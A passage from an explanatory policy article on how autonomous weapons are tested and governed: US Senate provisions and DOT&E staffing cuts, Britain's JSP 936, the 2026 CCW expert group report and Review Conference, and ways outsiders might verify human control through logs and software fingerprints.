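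Another provision would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could do more for assurance than a further definition of human judgement. Suppose ten units each use the same weapon 100 times, and each has one near miss in which it tracks a friendly aircraft. Each unit might treat its case as a fluke. A central record would show ten cases in 1,000 uses, and engineers could check whether the cases had anything in common.

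The bill would do little to slow the adoption of autonomous weapons, and was not intended to slow it. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It would forbid using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but, unlike a separate Senate bill, would not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

The House committee's version was less specific. It told the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let the department decide the rules. Liang called the Senate provisions' path to final passage uncertain. The provisions have no legal force until both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it.

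The Pentagon is meanwhile building the organisation that will use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November with target dates for choosing a commander, creating robotics careers and discussing new legal powers with Congress. The memo proposes that the defence secretary delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing. A one-page memo may have left testing to others, but someone will have to do it before the command starts work in October 2027.

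### Who would do the testing?

The Senate draft would make DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. DOT&E does not build or buy weapons, so it has less reason than a programme manager to approve a bad one. It also reports to Congress, which makes it one of the few sources of public information about whether US weapons work.

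In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He said the cut would remove duplication and save money, since the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations. Those organisations conduct most of the trials, while DOT&E mainly decides whether their test plans are adequate and reports independently on the results. The cut therefore reduces independent checking of the tests more than the capacity to run them.

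Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted both the request and the Senate provisions, a smaller office would have to assess a new and difficult class of weapons on that reduced budget.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on a retrained network. Suppose assessing one update properly takes an analyst four weeks, and the office can spare five analysts for 48 weeks a year, enough to assess 60 updates. If five weapon programmes each issue one update a month, the analysts can just keep up. With ten programmes, or half as many analysts, half the updates would reach service without an independent assessment. Automated tests could handle the repetitive work, but people would still have to judge whether the tests resembled wartime conditions.

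### How Britain covers decision aids

The UK's main policy is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to all AI in defence, from office software to weapons, so it covers an engagement-zone network even if a pilot makes every decision. The US directive deals mainly with whether a weapon selects its own targets. Other Pentagon policies on testing and AI can apply to decision aids like this network, but JSP 936 sets requirements for both aids and weapons in one document.

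JSP 936 requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Teams must assess the ethical risks of a project and manage them throughout its life, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. It also covers data, design, verification, validation and what happens after an update. This fits existing British safety practice, which requires the people responsible for a military system to produce an assurance case about safety, called a safety case.

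The British approach has a clear advantage for a range estimator because the team would have to explain who might be harmed if the display were wrong, even though the display cannot fire. A team following only the weapon categories in Directive 3000.09 could stop once it had established that the pilot selects the target. But like the Pentagon's proposed assurance framework, the British policy also has to cover payroll software, so it sets no maximum error for a range estimate.

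Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so its new weapons also need an Article 36 review. Lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre conduct these reviews, and the ministry does not normally publish them. Under both JSP 936 and the legal reviews, therefore, the ministry makes the final check on weapons it wants, although the checkers need not belong to the project team.

### What the UN expert group agreed

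The 128 parties to the CCW set out to agree on common elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Their expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report is not itself binding, but it is the most detailed text on these weapons that Russia, the United States, China and supporters of a treaty have all accepted.

The definition covers any system that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without an operator stepping in. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the group did not adopt proposals to judge a weapon by its purpose or main function instead of its capability. A battery designed to shoot down missiles could therefore count if it could also select and destroy a crewed aircraft.

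The report requires "control and human judgment" so that armed forces comply with international law. Earlier drafts listed measures such as limits on targets, area, duration and the number of engagements. The chair confirms in a United Nations transcript that the final report still specifies how people exercise control. Turkey's statement just before adoption shows that one measure concerns changes to a weapon's mission parameters. Turkey interpreted this measure as allowing autonomous functions, including those for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had already authorised. Under that interpretation, an officer could approve the parameters at dusk and a battery could then choose its own shots all night.

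The group agreed less on testing. According to the ICRC, the July draft called for trials in realistic and varied conditions. The final report contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, but Human Rights Watch reports that the group removed references to design and development, as well as those to predictability and reliability. During design and development, engineers make many of the choices that determine whether anyone can test a weapon.

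The revised draft kept the requirement about understanding but weakened it. The chair told delegates on 3 September that it is difficult to ensure that somebody understands a system, so the draft instead required that the system's use and effects can be understood (a United Nations transcript). A weapon with a clear 300-page manual can meet that requirement even if the operator on duty has not understood the weapon. The earlier wording would have given a reviewer a reason to test the operator.

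The report also covers legal reviews, responsibility and accountability, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. It mentions only international humanitarian law where earlier drafts had referred to international law as a whole, so it gives less guidance on police use of such weapons. Turkey stated for the record that the passage on legal reviews applies to each state only according to its existing obligations. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the report creates no new duty for it under Article 36 of that protocol.

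Supporters of a treaty got less than they wanted. Austria complained about important deletions that a few delegations had demanded at the last minute, but still called the result a solid basis for negotiations. That seems fair, because the elements give governments a shared list of subjects to legislate on. A weapons developer, however, could not use them as a test specification.

### Why the Review Conference did not order a treaty

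The expert group recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide how to continue. The UN General Assembly had already called for the group to complete them "with a view to future negotiations". In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By September it counted 70, just over half of the 128 parties. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single party could still block negotiations.

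*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that most states initially supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the following days, diplomats replaced "protocol" with "instrument" and allowed for non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

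*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes reports by Politico and NPR on what the main groups wanted. China's position comes from its September statement to the preparatory meeting.

| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | More discussion, but no formal negotiations |
| United States | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
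| France | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| China | Further development of rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland | New rules, but softened their demands in the final hours |

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. Turkey had also said publicly that the group's work should not form the basis of a binding instrument, which supports the diplomats' account of its position. Britain's public statement was more cautious. It asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support" and did not mention a treaty.

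Austria and its allies softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Under consensus rules, a state that wants no treaty can wait, while states that want one have to decide how much of their proposal to give up before the meeting ends.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition, as Løvold does, but the two countries played different roles. In the published accounts, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and rejected particular words on the last night, while the United States weakened the text and proposed a slower process. The accounts do not show whether the United States would have vetoed a negotiation that Russia accepted.

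The verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests. A UN committee with a mandate to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a binding treaty in 2024, but its mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW decision mentions no binding instrument. States must also agree on any outcome by consensus. A binding protocol is still possible, but Russia or the United States could block it in 2028, when the expert group is due to report, as easily as in 2026.

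Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to seek it elsewhere, as states did with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could require its members to share test results or accept inspections. It would bind the United States and Russia only if they joined, and neither has joined the mine or cluster munitions treaty.

### How much could an outsider verify?

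An outsider can read many of the rules but can see very little of how armed forces apply them.

| Claim | What an outsider can check today |
|---|---|
| A state has rules for autonomous weapons | The text, if the state publishes it |
| A weapon passed its legal or senior review | Usually only the government's word |
| Its range estimates are accurate enough | Almost nothing, because the missile data are secret |
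| It stays within its permitted area and time | Little before an attack, and wreckage or witnesses afterwards |
| A person exercised real judgement | Little without the system's logs |

The CCW has no inspectors, and the expert group did not create any. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Inspecting a drone's hardware would not settle whether it fits the group's definition, because a software update could quickly change what the drone can do.

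Governments could still reveal more without giving away a missile's range. For example, an air force could report, without stating distances, that it fired 299 missiles from close to the edge of the estimated zone, in stated weather and altitude bands, and that all of them reached their targets. Outsiders could then calculate that the failure rate was probably below 1%. Most air forces could not afford that many launches, but they could publish similar figures from simulated tests, labelled as simulations. An ally or an independent laboratory with the right clearances could witness the trials, so the public would not have to rely only on the air force's own count.

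Software versions are easier to track. A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A government could give a trusted auditor the fingerprint of the approved version, and the auditor could later compare it with the one in a weapon's log. If nobody had tampered with the log, a match would show that the force had used the approved software, though not that the software should have been approved.

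Logs could also help auditors check, in part, whether humans were in control. An auditor could find out how long operators had to decide, what their displays showed and how often they refused a recommendation, without publishing any of the targets. The Senate draft's requirement to keep data on target selection would help, but those records would still belong to the Pentagon, and Congress would have to insist on access.

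These measures would work best between allies or between a government and its own legislature, where somebody can punish a false report. They would offer much less assurance to an adversary, who would have to believe that the logs were genuine and that no second version of the software was ready to be installed. For now, a foreign government that wants to know whether a weapon selects its own targets has to rely on intelligence, the manufacturer's advertising, and what investigators find in the wreckage.
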